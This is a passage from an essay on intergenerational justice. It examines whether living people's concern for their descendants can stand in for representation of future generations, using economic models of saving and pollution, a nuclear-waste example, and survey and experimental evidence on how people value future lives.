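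The number *b* measures concern for the next generation as a whole, not for each child. If a mother of two gives *each* child half the weight she gives herself, *b* is 1, and according to the formula her concern never fades. If she gives each of them 0.9, *b* is 1.8 and the tenth generation counts about 357 times as much as she does. Plenty of parents would say they care about each of their children nearly as much as about themselves, but nobody behaves as if the tenth generation mattered that much. This is some evidence for Hubin, since real parents do not seem to multiply their concern down the generations as the first formula requires.

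A *b* of exactly 1 also has odd consequences. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, Kenneth Arrow (1973) considers a rule that gives all generations equal weight. Because the people now alive are a tiny fraction of everyone who may live over thousands of years, they would have to save virtually everything, which Arrow calls "offensive to common sense". The usual remedy is to give later generations smaller and smaller weights. Arrow thinks the results fit common sense better, but the basis for the weights seems arbitrary to him. In a later lecture, he notes that people save partly for their heirs and discount the future when they save, which suggests that in practice *b* is below 1.

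The way a parent combines her own welfare with her child's also matters. HET Website gives the example of a father and son who would each get 100 units of satisfaction from a slice of cake, though the father reckons his son's enjoyment at only 80. If he wants the largest total, he favours himself. But if he wants whichever of them is worse off to do as well as possible, he gives his son the larger share, about 56 per cent, to make up for the enjoyment he thinks his son lacks. Over many generations, a father with this second aim would starve himself for the sake of his last descendant. I doubt that anyone is like this, but the example shows that a parent who discounts his child's welfare need not favour himself. We therefore can't tell what later people will receive just from knowing that parents care about their children.

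### Arrow's and Dasgupta's economies

Soon after *A Theory of Justice* came out, Arrow and another economist, Partha Dasgupta, each modelled how much Rawls's parties would agree to save. In both models, a parent values her descendants' consumption but not the concern those descendants would have for their own children.

Suga and Udagawa (2007), in *Axiomatic Re-examination of the Maximin Principle in Arrow-Dasgupta Economy*, restate Arrow's model. Each generation inherits a stock, consumes part of it and invests the rest, much as in Howarth's society. Its welfare depends on its own consumption and on that of a fixed number of generations after it, with later generations counting for less. Arrow applied the *maximin* rule, which selects the plan that makes the worst-off generation as well off as possible. He assumed that investment is productive enough that a generation gains more satisfaction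 from passing on a unit than from consuming it.

The result is a sawtooth path, in which consumption repeatedly rises and falls back. The example again starts with a stock of 140 units, and planted corn doubles. Each generation cares about its own consumption and its children's, with *b* at 0.75. Satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, so doubling a small ration adds as much as doubling a large one. Under the maximin plan, generation 0 eats 60 units, generation 1 eats 90, and the pattern repeats forever. If each generation also cared about its grandchildren, consumption would rise for three generations before falling back.

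Generation 2 seems to have a legitimate grievance. It eats a third less than its parents and a third less than its children, only because of when it was born. Any extra corn for it would have to come out of generation 1's 90 units. The plan does not allow this because generation 0, already one of the worst off, counts those units as part of its own welfare. Arrow, as HET Website quotes him, found it "at least questionable" that the pattern corresponds to any intuitive idea of justice.

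Later generations also have reason to abandon the plan. In *Characterization of the Maximin Choice Function in a Simple Dynamic Economy*, Suga and Udagawa credit this finding to Dasgupta. In the example, generation 1 inherits 160 units and is supposed to eat 90. Generation 0 has already made its sacrifice, so if generation 1 applies the same rule afresh, it counts only itself and those who come after. It will then eat about 69 units and leave more for its children, who are supposed to eat about 103. Those children will revise the plan in turn.

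Generation 0 cut its consumption to 60 so that its children could consume 90, but they consume only 69. Generation 0 would have been happier if everyone had stayed at 70. Later descendants gain from the change of plan, because consumption now rises with every generation. Breaking a plan is therefore not always bad for remote descendants, but those who made the original plan could not rely on it.

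HET Website reports that Guillermo Calvo criticised how Arrow and Dasgupta modelled family feeling. Calvo used the whole-welfare formula and showed that, in a standard model of economic growth, the maximin plan can be one that later generations will keep. One reason is that a constant *b* makes a grandmother and her daughter agree on how much each later generation should count relative to the one before it. Leininger (1985) examined a wider range of cases in *Rawls' Maximin Criterion and Time-Consistency* and found that the best plan and a plan that people will keep "may or may not be compatible".

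Another reason Arrow's result doesn't test living people's concern is that the maximin rule directly counts the welfare of every generation, however remote. Concern for descendants makes consumption uneven across generations in Arrow's model, but later generations are protected without it. Suga and Udagawa show that if nobody cares about descendants at all, the rule still leads to constant consumption, which in the example means 70 units for everyone.

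Simmons (1975), in *Intertemporal Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describes another case that Dasgupta worked out, which is closer to the reply about living people's concern. Each generation chooses the rate of saving that suits it best, taking the next generation's rate as given. Nobody has a reason to depart from the resulting plan, but it may be inefficient, meaning that another plan might be better for one generation and worse for none. If people care nothing for their descendants, they save nothing. Simmons thought this dependence on concern for descendants was a serious weakness, because he doubted that economists had established altruism firmly enough to build it into such models.

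With the corn numbers, each generation plants three sevenths of what it inherits, so the stock and consumption both shrink by a seventh each time, even though everyone cares about their children. If parents have the same *b* of 0.75 but value their children's whole welfare, they plant three quarters and the stock grows by half each time. The table shows what each generation eats.

| | Generation 0 | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
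|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Howarth's equal shares | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Arrow's maximin plan | 60 | 90 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Dasgupta's separate choices | 80 | 69 | 59 | 50 | 17 |
| Separate choices, whole welfare valued | 35 | 53 | 79 | 118 | about 2,000 |

Parents in the last two rows love their children equally, in the sense that they use the same *b*, but the tenth generation gets 17 units in the third row and about 2,000 in the last. A parent in the third row knows that her daughter will plant some of her inheritance, but gives no value to the planted part. The figure in the last row also depends on corn doubling every generation. Concern shrinks by only a quarter at each step while the corn doubles, so sacrifices for remote people look well worth making.

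### Harms that skip generations

Savings reach later generations only by passing through the ones in between. If a woman wants her grandchildren to inherit a well-run farm, she has to leave it to her children, who live on it in the meantime. Even people who care only about their near descendants can therefore help remote ones. Each generation looks after the next, and capital accumulates without anyone having to think about the year 2500. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, notes that Rawls discussed justice between generations only in economic matters, where this chain of concern is most convincing.

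Hubin saw that a rule making each generation set aside some of its capital for the next does not ensure that natural resources are conserved, even if it seems adequate for accumulating capital. A generation can run down a forest or an aquifer while leaving its children plenty of machines. Since capital itself depends on natural resources, the rule must eventually fail for capital too.

A delayed harm is harder still to account for, because it doesn't affect the generations in between. If the clay pit leaks in 500 years, some sixteen generations will drink clean water and be slightly richer because the town did not pay for the vault. Anyone who cares only about the first few of them has a reason to choose the pit. The lecture notes from Pomona College make this objection to Rawls's limit of two generations, on the grounds that poisoning people three generations away is just as bad as poisoning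 people two generations away.

Such cases are realistic. Page's *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* lists the effects of radioactive material from nuclear power and climate change from coal among the very long-lived harms of producing energy. A warming climate also harms people much sooner, so concern for our children gives us some reason to prevent it. Well-buried radioactive waste comes closer to harming only distant generations.

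The whole-welfare formula does give remote victims some weight, so we can apply it to the town. The vault would take 30 units from the living, and the leak would take 100 from its victims. With *b* at 0.5, the residents would build the vault to protect their children, whose loss they count as 50, but not their grandchildren, whose loss they count as 25. With *b* at 0.9, they would build it to prevent the leak in 150 years, which harms roughly the fifth generation, because they count that loss as 59. They would not build it to prevent the leak in 500 years, which harms roughly the seventeenth generation, because they count that loss as only 17. They would do so only if *b* were above 0.93.

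Unlike the corn, the harm does not change in a way that offsets the fading concern. A defender of the pit might suggest investing money now to compensate the victims, but this would depend on sixteen generations preserving the fund. The initial investment could be small. If investments double every generation, less than a thousandth of a unit would grow to 100 units by the seventeenth. But any earlier generation could spend the fund on its own children, and if they behaved like the parents in Dasgupta's case, they would use it up. Someone whose well is poisoned also may not regard money as a remedy.

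The formula also relies on a contestable view of welfare. It assumes that a leak can make a woman's life go worse even if it happens centuries after her death. Some philosophers accept this because they think a person's life goes better when the things she wanted happen, whether or not she finds out. But if welfare depends on what people experience, the leak doesn't worsen the life of the daughter or of anyone else who dies before it. Concern for the welfare of these people then gives the living no reason to prevent it. This matters less in ordinary saving, because parents usually live to see how their children are doing.

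Howarth's chain handles this case better, at least while the damage is reversible. If the town chooses the pit, its children inherit a duty to dig up the waste or to leave their own children able to do so. Either way, the town has saved 30 units by leaving someone else to pay for the cleanup, and Howarth can object to that without mentioning the seventeenth generation. If nobody can ever dig the waste up, he can still say that the town has left its children unable to pass on a safe valley. But that complaint belongs to today's children, who will drink clean water all their lives, and it concerns an illness that none of them will live to see.

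## Whose descendants are cared for

Even if people cared as much about distant descendants as about their children, their concern would cover only their own descendants. Rawls stipulated that every member of the next generation has someone who cares about them, but real populations don't meet this condition. Some people have no children, and some care little for the children they have. Many future people will descend from people who have little say in any agreement.

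Political language often blurs the difference between one's own descendants and everyone's. The legal scholar Buchanan observes that both sides in almost every American policy debate appeal to the interests of "children and grandchildren", and that the phrase sometimes stands for all future generations. A voter who hears it may be thinking only of their own children and grandchildren.

People without children often care about nieces, pupils or young people in general, so living people who make an agreement can take into account some people outside their own families. But most people care much more about their own children than about anyone else's, and this affects the agreement they reach.

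### Three parties and five children

Suppose Ruth has four children, Tom has one and Joan has none. The three adults bargain over 120 units of some resource, and if they fail to agree, nobody gets any. Each adult's gain is proportional to what his or her family receives. Levine and colleagues' formula selects the division with the largest product of gains, which is 40 units for each family, counting Joan as a family of one. Ruth and Tom then each share their family's 40 units with their children. The table shows what each person receives in this case and in some variations.

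| | Ruth | Each of Ruth's children | Tom | Tom's child | Joan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents care about each child as much as themselves | 8 | 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Parents care about each child half as much | 13.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 | 13.3 | 40 |
| Ruth cares fully, Tom not at all | 8 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Parents care fully, but Joan could get 30 units without a deal | 6 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 60 |
| All eight people have seats | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

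In the top row, both parents love their children as much as themselves, yet Tom's child gets two and a half times as much as each of Ruth's, because Ruth's family of five has only one seat. Providing for more people does not strengthen her claim. If we multiplied her gain by five to account for them, the product would be five times as large for every division, so the same division would still be best.

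Ruth's choice to have four children could justify giving less to her, but not to her children, who did not choose to have three siblings.

The fourth row shows what happens to the children of people with little bargaining power. Joan can do fairly well without an agreement, so the others have to offer her more. Every child's share falls by a quarter, even though Ruth and Tom love their children as much as before. Poor families who have to accept almost any terms are in a similar position, and including the parents in the bargaining does not give their children the protection that richer children get.

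A veil of ignorance would help larger families, since any of the three adults might turn out to be Ruth.

### Descendants in common

Rivalry between families looks less serious over longer periods because families merge. If Tom's child has children with Ruth's child, Tom and Ruth share those grandchildren. A person born *n* generations from now can have up to 2ⁿ ancestors in the present generation, which is 32 after five generations, 1,024 after ten and about 131,000 after seventeen.

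*Intergenerational Solidarity* (2024), from the Jesuit Centre for Faith and Justice, estimates that someone with three children, each of whom has an average of 2.2 children, would have about 50,000 descendants in 250 years. That requires generations of about twenty years. With thirty-year generations, the number is about a thousand, which is still far too many for anyone to favour individually.

These descendants have many other ancestors. Nottingham, in *the k values of speculative kinship*, points out that if you have two children and each of them has two, you share your grandchildren with four people besides your partner. After another generation, there are at least twenty such people. Nottingham estimates that if everyone has children, you will share some descendant with every other member of your generation after about 17 or 18 generations, which is roughly when the 500-year leak would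 reach the town's wells.

The real numbers are smaller because family lines cross. An essay from the University of Houston puts Charlemagne about forty generations back. Forty doublings would give each of us more than a trillion ancestors in that generation, many more than have ever lived, so the same people must appear repeatedly in the family tree. The article *Pedigree collapse* gives the example of Alfonso XII of Spain, who had four great-grandparents instead of eight. Lines cross most often where people marry within a village or social class, and a family's descendants there may remain in a small group for a long time.

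*Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje 2022) gives a formula that can be used to estimate how quickly family lines mix. Suppose there are ten equally large families, and in each generation a descendant has a 30 per cent chance of moving or marrying into another family. The chance that a descendant belongs to the original family is then about 22 per cent after five generations and 12 per cent after ten. It approaches 10 per cent, the chance if people were assigned to families at random.

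This helps defenders of indirect inclusion. Ruth can favour her own children by leaving them a house, but she cannot do much for her tenth generation by favouring one family over another, because she does not know who those people will be or where they will live. If she wants them to have clean water, she has to want it for the whole population they will belong to, including people not descended from her. Her concern for remote descendants is therefore almost impartial in practice, even though it stems from partiality towards her own family.

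Only remote descendants are shared by many people, and concern for remote descendants is weak. A great-grandchild usually has just eight great-grandparents, so the hundreds of families in a town can still be rivals, each favoring its own great-grandchildren. Joan has no descendants, and some people who have children will have no living descendants after a few generations.

### Leaving it to the other ancestors

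Sharing descendants also gives people less reason to act. Suppose that protecting somebody ten generations from now costs $100 today, and that each of that person's 1,024 ancestors values the protection at $1. Together they value it at more than ten times what it costs, but no single ancestor will spend $100 on something worth $1 to her. Economists call this kind of protection a *public good*, because each ancestor benefits from it whether or not she contributes. If all the ancestors contributed, each would need to give only about 10 cents.

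This problem is rarely so severe for grandparents. If each of four grandparents values a child's safety at 150 units, any one of them would pay the 100 alone, so they only have to decide who pays.

Nesje's main model concerns a slightly different case, in which people care about other families' children but can save only for their own. There are N equally large families, and each generation lives for one period. People consume part of their wealth and leave the rest to their children, for whom it grows by a fixed factor. They place a weight of α_D on their own children's whole welfare and a combined weight of α_C on the welfare of all other families' children. The remaining weight, 1 − α_D − α_C, is on their satisfaction from their own consumption, which rises with the logarithm of the amount consumed.

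If each family decides separately, the share of its wealth that it saves is

s = α_D + α_C² / [(N − 1)(1 − α_D − α_C) + α_C]

If the families agree on a common rate, they save

s* = α_D + α_C

The fraction in the formula for s arises because Ruth cares about Tom's child, who will care about Ruth's grandchildren. This indirect concern gives Ruth slightly more reason to save for her own descendants. The effect disappears as the number of families grows, because Tom's child then cares very little about any one other family.

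Howarth's corn doubles when planted. If α_D is 0.5 and α_C is 0.2, two families acting separately plant 58 per cent of their corn, ten plant about 51 per cent, and a thousand plant almost exactly 50 per cent. At 50 per cent, a stock of 140 units never grows, and each generation eats 70 units. An agreement would raise the rate to 70 per cent. The present generation would then eat 42 units, their children 59 and the tenth generation about 1,200. Everyone alive today would prefer this outcome, provided that later generations keep to the same rule, but none of them will bring it about by planting more on their own.

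The economist Amartya Sen named this problem the "isolation paradox" in 1961. Whether it arises depends on how people feel about other adults as well as other children. If Ruth cares about Tom's child but not about Tom, she would like Tom to save more. If she cares about Tom too, she weighs the benefit to his child against what Tom gives up. She will then want him to save more than he chooses to only if the weight she gives his child relative to Tom is greater than the weight she gives her own children relative to herself. Nesje thinks people's feelings probably fit this condition.

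If Nesje is right, saving is a poor guide to how much living people care about the future. The economist William Nordhaus based a well-known climate model on market behaviour and arrived at a rate that discounts later welfare by 1.5 per cent a year. If a generation lasts thirty years, this gives the next one a weight of about 64 per cent. Nesje supposes that concern for other families' children would raise this weight by a tenth, and finds that the discount rate should then be 1.2 per cent. If it would raise the weight by a fifth, the rate should be 0.9 per cent, and welfare a hundred years from now would count 81 per cent more than on Nordhaus's figures. These increases are illustrations, since Nesje did not measure anyone's concern, but they help the defender of indirect inclusion because living people may care about future people more than their saving suggests.

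### When families compete

Nesje's families save too little, but each family's saving is at least good for the future. Asheim and Nesje (2015), in *Destructive intergenerational altruism*, describe an economy in which saving can be harmful. It contains a very large number of identical families, and each cares only about its own line. Parents give their children's whole welfare a weight of α, and they keep adding to the family's capital until

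α(1 + f′(k)) = 1

where f′(k) is the extra output from one more unit of capital. If there is only one kind of capital, strong concern is good for later generations. Capital rises to a steady level, and the outcome satisfies several standards of fairness between generations, including one that treats all generations equally.

Asheim and Nesje then divide capital into two kinds. "Brown" capital produces more than "green" capital, but its total stock pollutes the air and reduces everyone's satisfaction by the same proportion. No family is large enough to affect the total noticeably, so a family that switched to green capital would be poorer and breathe the same air. Every family therefore holds brown capital. The more parents care about their children, the more brown capital they leave them. Output approaches a ceiling while the damage keeps growing, and as α approaches 1, long-run welfare falls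 towards zero.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Let output be 100k/(k + 100), let satisfaction be the square root of consumption, and let brown capital multiply satisfaction by e^(−k/1000). Green capital is a tenth less productive but harmless. Long-run welfare is then:

| Weight on children (α) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families choose separately and hold brown capital | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
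| A rule allows only green capital | 6.9 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 9.5 |

When families choose separately, stronger concern for their descendants helps up to a point by making those descendants richer, but beyond that point the extra pollution outweighs the extra wealth. When a rule allows only green capital, stronger concern always helps. The model therefore implies that strong love for one's own children is no substitute for a rule about pollution, and may make the rule more urgent. It does not imply that loving one's children is usually bad for the future.

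Asheim and Nesje find that the outcome is no better when people care equally about everyone's descendants instead of only their own. One family's saving has a negligible effect on the welfare of the whole next generation, so each family leaves the saving to the others and nobody saves anything.

This is a problem for any attempt to protect future people through uncoordinated concern. Parents who care specially about their own children have a reason to save, but also a reason to pollute other people's air. Parents who care equally about all children don't have that reason to pollute, but in a large population they have no reason to save either. Real people fall in between, and most of what they leave goes to their own families.

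### What a binding agreement changes

The reply about descendants concerns what people would *agree* to, and an agreement that binds everyone can solve both problems. Nesje's families can require each other to save 70 per cent. Asheim and Nesje's families don't care about each other's children, but each family's own children suffer from the others' pollution, so the families can agree to ban brown capital or tax it out of use. Free-riding is therefore a strong objection to relying on voluntary saving, but not to a theory that assumes people will comply with the principles they choose.

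The agreement could still do harm if it simply required everyone to save more. In their chapter *Intergenerational altruism*, Nesje and Asheim (2020) distinguish between helping later generations by accumulating capital and helping them by controlling emissions. Where emissions controls are too weak, accumulating capital may worsen the climate, whereas controlling emissions improves it.

Rivalry remains when families want different things or must divide the cost of something they all want. Suppose that the town's clay pit would leak in forty years and each of the five children would lose 20 units. A vault would cost 30 units, and because it would stand on common land, nobody can build it without the others' consent. If the parents count their children's losses as their own, the vault is worth 80 units to Ruth and 20 to Tom. It is worth nothing to Joan, who expects to be dead by then.

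The product of their gains is largest if each gains about 23 units. Ruth then pays about 57 units, of which 30 build the vault, 23 go to Joan and 3 go to Tom. All five children end up with clean water, but Ruth's lose part of what she could have left them, and Joan is paid to consent to a safeguard that costs her nothing. If Ruth has only 40 units to spend, Joan must accept less or the vault will not be built.

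An agreement also protects outsiders only as far as the parties care about them. The three families might prefer to send the waste to another valley, where none of their children will live. Shared ancestry gives them some reason not to do this if the waste will leak in 500 years, since their descendants may well be living in that valley by then, but hardly any if it will leak in 40. Including everyone now alive in the agreement would make the valley's residents parties to it, but a child there whose parents did not care about her would still depend on the goodwill of strangers.

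Cooperation also does not increase the parties' total concern. Nesje states that the agreed rate gives future people no more weight than the present generation's preferences give them. If α_D and α_C summed to only 0.3, families that cooperated perfectly would plant 30 per cent of their corn, and the stock would shrink by 40 per cent in every generation. The agreement would be efficient for the people who made it, and none of them would want to plant more.

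## How much living people value distant generations

Estimates of how much living people care about future generations differ enormously. Some imply that most people would save one stranger today rather than dozens a century from now, while others imply that people value their grandchildren's generation at least as highly as their own.

### Lives saved now or later

In *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (1994), Cropper, Aydede and Portney report on telephone surveys of about 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. Interviewers described two pollution-control programmes that cost the same and said the government could afford only one. In one version, the first would save 100 lives now and the second 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question changed the number of future lives or the date, and other households were asked about different periods. From the answers, the researchers estimated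 how many future lives the median respondent considered equivalent to one life today.

| Years until the lives are saved | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives equivalent to one saved today | 2.3 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 44 |

The weight falls fastest over the first 25 years. After that, the number of lives roughly doubles every 25 years, so each generation counts for about half as much as the one before it, much as descendants do for parents whose *b* is 0.5. Opinions varied widely around these medians. Saving 100 people now was preferred to saving 7,000 in 100 years by 47 per cent of respondents, but about a tenth chose the future programme even when it saved fewer people.

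If the town's residents were like the median respondent, they would count a loss of 100 units in 25 years as a loss of only about 17, so they would not give up 30 units for the vault, even though many of them would live to drink from the poisoned wells. People surely care more than that about themselves and their children, so the figures probably measure something besides concern.

The reasons people gave support the same conclusion. In the Washington area, interviewers asked those who always chose the present programme why they did so. About 31 per cent said technological progress would provide other ways to save people in the future, and 15 per cent said the future is uncertain. Another 32 per cent said one should live day by day, which could express indifference or resignation. Cropper and colleagues acknowledge that people who relied on technological progress may not have been answering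 the question asked.

Cropper and colleagues also found that people with children under 18 at home discounted lives saved 25 or more years later more heavily than other people did, by about 1.45 percentage points a year. This is awkward for anyone who relies on parental concern to include future people. Taken at face value, it means that, to match a life saved today, these people required about 1.4 times as many lives saved in 25 years as other people did, and about four times as many in a century. Cropper and colleagues suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are still children. A parent who thinks this way cares about particular children and has no special interest in whoever is alive in 2100.

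### What changes when the question mentions grandchildren

In 2003, Shane Frederick asked 401 people several versions of such questions and found that their answers depended heavily on the wording. Many versions showed no preference for the present generation. In one, described by Graham, Bland and colleagues in *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (2017), respondents chose between a programme that would save 300 people in their own generation and one that would save 100 in each of their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Eighty per cent chose the second. If they had weighted lives in 25 and 50 years as Cropper's median respondent did, the second programme would have been worth only about 126 present lives, and they would have chosen the first.

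Graham and colleagues then asked nearly 10,000 British adults about similar choices, in face-to-face interviews with a random sample of households. One policy would save 3 million lives in the respondent's own generation, 2 million in their children's and 1 million in their grandchildren's. A second would save none in their own generation and 3 million in each of the other two. A third would save 2 million in each. The researchers worried that people were choosing the third policy only because equal shares looked fair, so in later interviews they changed it to save 1, 2 and 3 million. They also asked about preventing disastrous floods, with the same proportions. The table gives the percentage who chose each policy.

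| | Most for own generation | Nothing for own generation | Third policy | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives, third policy equal | 13 | 26 | 54 | 8 |
| Lives, third policy rising | 23 | 22 | 51 | 5 |
| Floods, third policy equal | 29 | 26 | 40 | 6 |
| Floods, third policy rising | 32 | 21 | 40 | 8 |

In either version, anyone who prefers the third policy to the first gives a life in their grandchildren's generation at least as much weight as one in their own. About half of the respondents had this preference. Cropper's median respondent gave a life saved in 50 years one eleventh the weight of a life saved today.

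The British survey has limits too. All the policies saved the same total number of lives, so nobody had to say how many future lives they would give up to save one today. The questions also went no further than grandchildren. The survey shows that many people reject discounting across the generations of a family they can picture, but not whether they would reject it for the tenth generation.

When the question was about saving lives, people who had never been responsible for a child were more likely to favour their own generation than people who had brought up children in the past, with odds about 1.4 to 1.5 times as high. There was no clear difference for floods. Perhaps parents think of their family when an interviewer mentions "your grandchildren's generation", but not when the interviewer mentions anonymous people at a future date. If so, how much their concern protects later people depends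 on how those people are described to them.

### How many generations people say should count

In *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship and increasing the temporal scope*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked 603 Americans how many future generations "we" should have in mind when making collective decisions. They defined a generation as everyone born within 25 years. Most participants cared less about people further away in time, as is usual, and their average answer was nine generations. About a fifth showed high concern that did not fade with distance, and their average was nineteen. When the question was about government legislation, the two groups averaged eight and fourteen.

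Nine generations is 225 years, which would include the leak in 150 years but not the one in 500. In two further studies, participants rated how obligated they felt towards people up to 100 generations away, or divided 100 points of moral concern among the generations. Law and colleagues found that concern was close to zero after about fifty generations.

These answers probably overstate how far ordinary concern reaches. The question began with the statement that protecting the world for future generations is "a universal value that most people share", and people could agree without giving anything up. A few very large answers must also have raised the average in the group that averaged nine, since the standard deviation was seventeen and nobody could answer with a number below zero. And a person can think that the government should have the ninth generation in mind while giving that generation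 hardly any weight.

A later American study, *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026), compared people's own concern with the concern they thought others felt. Participants saw a list of the present generation and the next fifty, and marked which ones belonged in their "moral circle", according to Good Good Good's *New study*. The researchers write in the Miami Herald that their two surveys, of 1,000 adults in all, found substantial concern for future generations. Participants also systematically underestimated how much other Americans cared. This could matter because people who think they are alone in caring may see little point in making a sacrifice.

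Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) drew on thirteen studies with 161,633 participants and found that people in many countries and demographic groups felt responsible to future generations. This feeling predicted environmentally friendly behaviour, and it depended less on political ideology than feeling personally responsible for climate change did.

### Experiments with real money

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment in which people had to take less for themselves to benefit later groups. Each "generation" was a group of five players who shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

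About 68 per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, giving up half of what they could have had. But the minority who took more were enough to empty most of the pools. Only 4 of the 18 pools that continued to a second generation were still full, and none survived to the fourth. If each player independently has a 68 per cent chance of taking no more than a fair share, all five players in a group will do so only about 15 per cent of the time.

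Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take, and everyone took the median amount proposed. All 20 pools survived. Voting let three generous players overrule two greedy ones and reassured people who were willing to sacrifice only if others did. The share of cooperative players rose to 88 per cent. When the vote bound only three of the five players, many pools were lost again.

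The game supports the idea that agreements can protect later people even without family feeling, because the next group consisted of strangers. It is weaker evidence about remote generations, because the group immediately after the players always benefits. No player had to protect the tenth group in a way that did nothing for the second, but the residents must do this if the clay pit will leak in 500 years.

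Other researchers have found broadly similar results. Lohse and Waichman (2020) studied laboratory groups that could contribute to a benefit for later groups (*The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*). The groups seldom gave enough unless members could punish each other, and punishment only partly solved the problem. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of receiving the pool themselves in the next generation (*Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*). These players generally cooperated more, so some of what looks like concern for the future may be self-interest.

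*Climate Action for (My) Children* (Fornwagner and Hauser, 2021) directly tested whether parents' ties to their children affect how much they spend on the climate. The researchers recruited 368 parents who were out in Innsbruck with a child aged 7 to 14, and gave each parent €69. Parents could keep the money or spend it on up to 46 trees. Foresters would plant the trees nearby and expected them to live at least 120 years. The researchers randomly assigned each parent to decide alone or in front of a strange adult, a strange child or their own child.

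Parents spent about 82 per cent of the money on trees, and two thirds of parents spent all of it on them. Those who decided alone bought 37.1 trees on average, and those whose own child was watching bought 39.6. The difference was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as education and employment, and even then the evidence was weak. One reason for the weak evidence may be that so many parents were already buying as many trees as they could.

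The parents were spending a windfall on an unusually attractive scheme, so we can't infer that they would give up four fifths of their savings. We also don't know that they bought the trees for their descendants, since everyone benefits from less carbon dioxide. The number of children a parent had did not significantly predict how many trees they bought.

### Four reasons for choosing the present

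A person who declines to help later people may care little about them. She may also doubt that the help will reach them, expect them to be so rich that they won't need it, or find the sacrifice too great. Let *c* be the welfare she would lose by acting and *m* the welfare that later people would gain if the help arrived. Let *p* be the chance that it arrives, and *w* the weight she gives each unit of their welfare compared with her own. She will act if

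w × p × m > c

Suppose a woman is asked to help pay for a sea wall, which would reduce her welfare by 10 units and raise later people's by 40. She will refuse if she gives their welfare a fifth of the weight of her own, since 40 units then count as 8. She will also refuse if she cares about them as much as herself but thinks there is only a one in five chance that anyone will maintain the wall. Even if she expects it to be maintained, she will refuse if she thinks later people will be rich enough to move inland easily, so that the wall would benefit them by only 8 units, or if paying would reduce her own welfare by 50 units instead of 10. A survey that records only her refusal doesn't show which of these reasons she had.

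Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting an outcome because it produces less welfare from discounting the welfare itself. He also distinguishes discounting one's own future from discounting other people's. Cropper's questions mix the last two, because many respondents could expect to be alive in 25 years.

Only a low *w* counts directly against indirect inclusion. If future people had seats, their representatives would also object to spending money on a wall that nobody would maintain. They would have less reason to ask for sacrifices if they expected future people to be rich, and they would have to weigh their requests against what those requests took from the living. So if living people hold back mainly because they reasonably doubt that their help will arrive, giving future people seats would not change much.

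Some evidence suggests that the other three factors matter. In the voting version of Hauser's game, reducing the chance of another generation by 10 percentage points made a group about 5 points less likely to preserve the pool. Lowering the amount the group could safely take by 10 units, which meant players had to give up more to preserve the pool, reduced that likelihood by about 15 points. In both cases, players presumably cared about the next group as much as before.

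*How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) reports surveys and experiments in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, designed partly to separate concern for future people from trust in institutions and beliefs about whether policies work. In all four countries, most respondents said they cared about future generations.

The Good Lobby's *How much are we willing to sacrifice to protect future generations' interests* reports that people who expected living standards to rise were more willing to make sacrifices for future generations, although economists might predict the opposite. The share who expected a rise was 23 per cent in Spain, 29 per cent in Sweden, 52 per cent in South Korea and 83 per cent in China. These people also had more confidence in politics, so perhaps they thought their sacrifices would achieve something.

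Trends in opinion are hard to interpret for the same reason. In Ipsos' *People and Climate Change 2025* (2025), 64 per cent of people across 32 countries agreed that individuals who fail to act on climate change are failing future generations. Agreement had fallen in every country since 2021. Over roughly the same period, concern about the effects of climate change on people's own country rose in 18 of the 27 countries with earlier figures. People may now care less about their descendants, or they may have stopped believing that individuals can do much about the climate.

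None of these studies isolates *w* for people 500 years away. They give good reason to think that many living people value the next two generations highly, at least when reminded who those generations are. Most of the evidence suggests that concern fades beyond that, though for a minority of people it does not.

### Whether people may care less about later generations

If people care less about later generations, they may also be justified in doing so. The simplest justification is a *pure time preference*, which counts welfare for less merely because it comes later. Riedener calculates in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that if welfare lost only 0.01% of its weight each year, our interests would count more than 10⁴³ times as much as those of people living in a million years. The same rate makes little difference over 500 years. The leak would still count as 95 units, and the town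 should still build the vault.

Riedener rejects even that small rate. He imagines that the universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. If your partner's birthday is the day after the freeze begins by the calendar, it is now more than a thousand years away, but you have no less reason to buy a present. The economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit likewise argued in 1992 that a person's date of birth is morally irrelevant. We do not think someone's pain matters less because she lives a thousand miles away, and being a thousand years away seems no different.

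A better justification appeals to relationships. We may care more about our children than about strangers, and later generations are less closely related to us. Riedener attributes one version of this argument to the philosopher Andreas Mogensen. Just as a woman is less closely related to her great-grandchildren than to her grandchildren, the present generation may be less closely related to each successive generation, and so may be entitled to care less about it. Mogensen has to speak of whole generations because an individual may be no less related to a random person in ten thousand years than to a random person today.

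This would explain why the discounting follows generations without giving any importance to time itself. But Riedener points out that kinship can justify only limited discounting. Your descendants are all at least as closely related to you as a complete stranger is, and you ought to care considerably about strangers. Like gratitude and friendship, kinship gives us reasons to do more for some people without reducing what we owe to everyone else.

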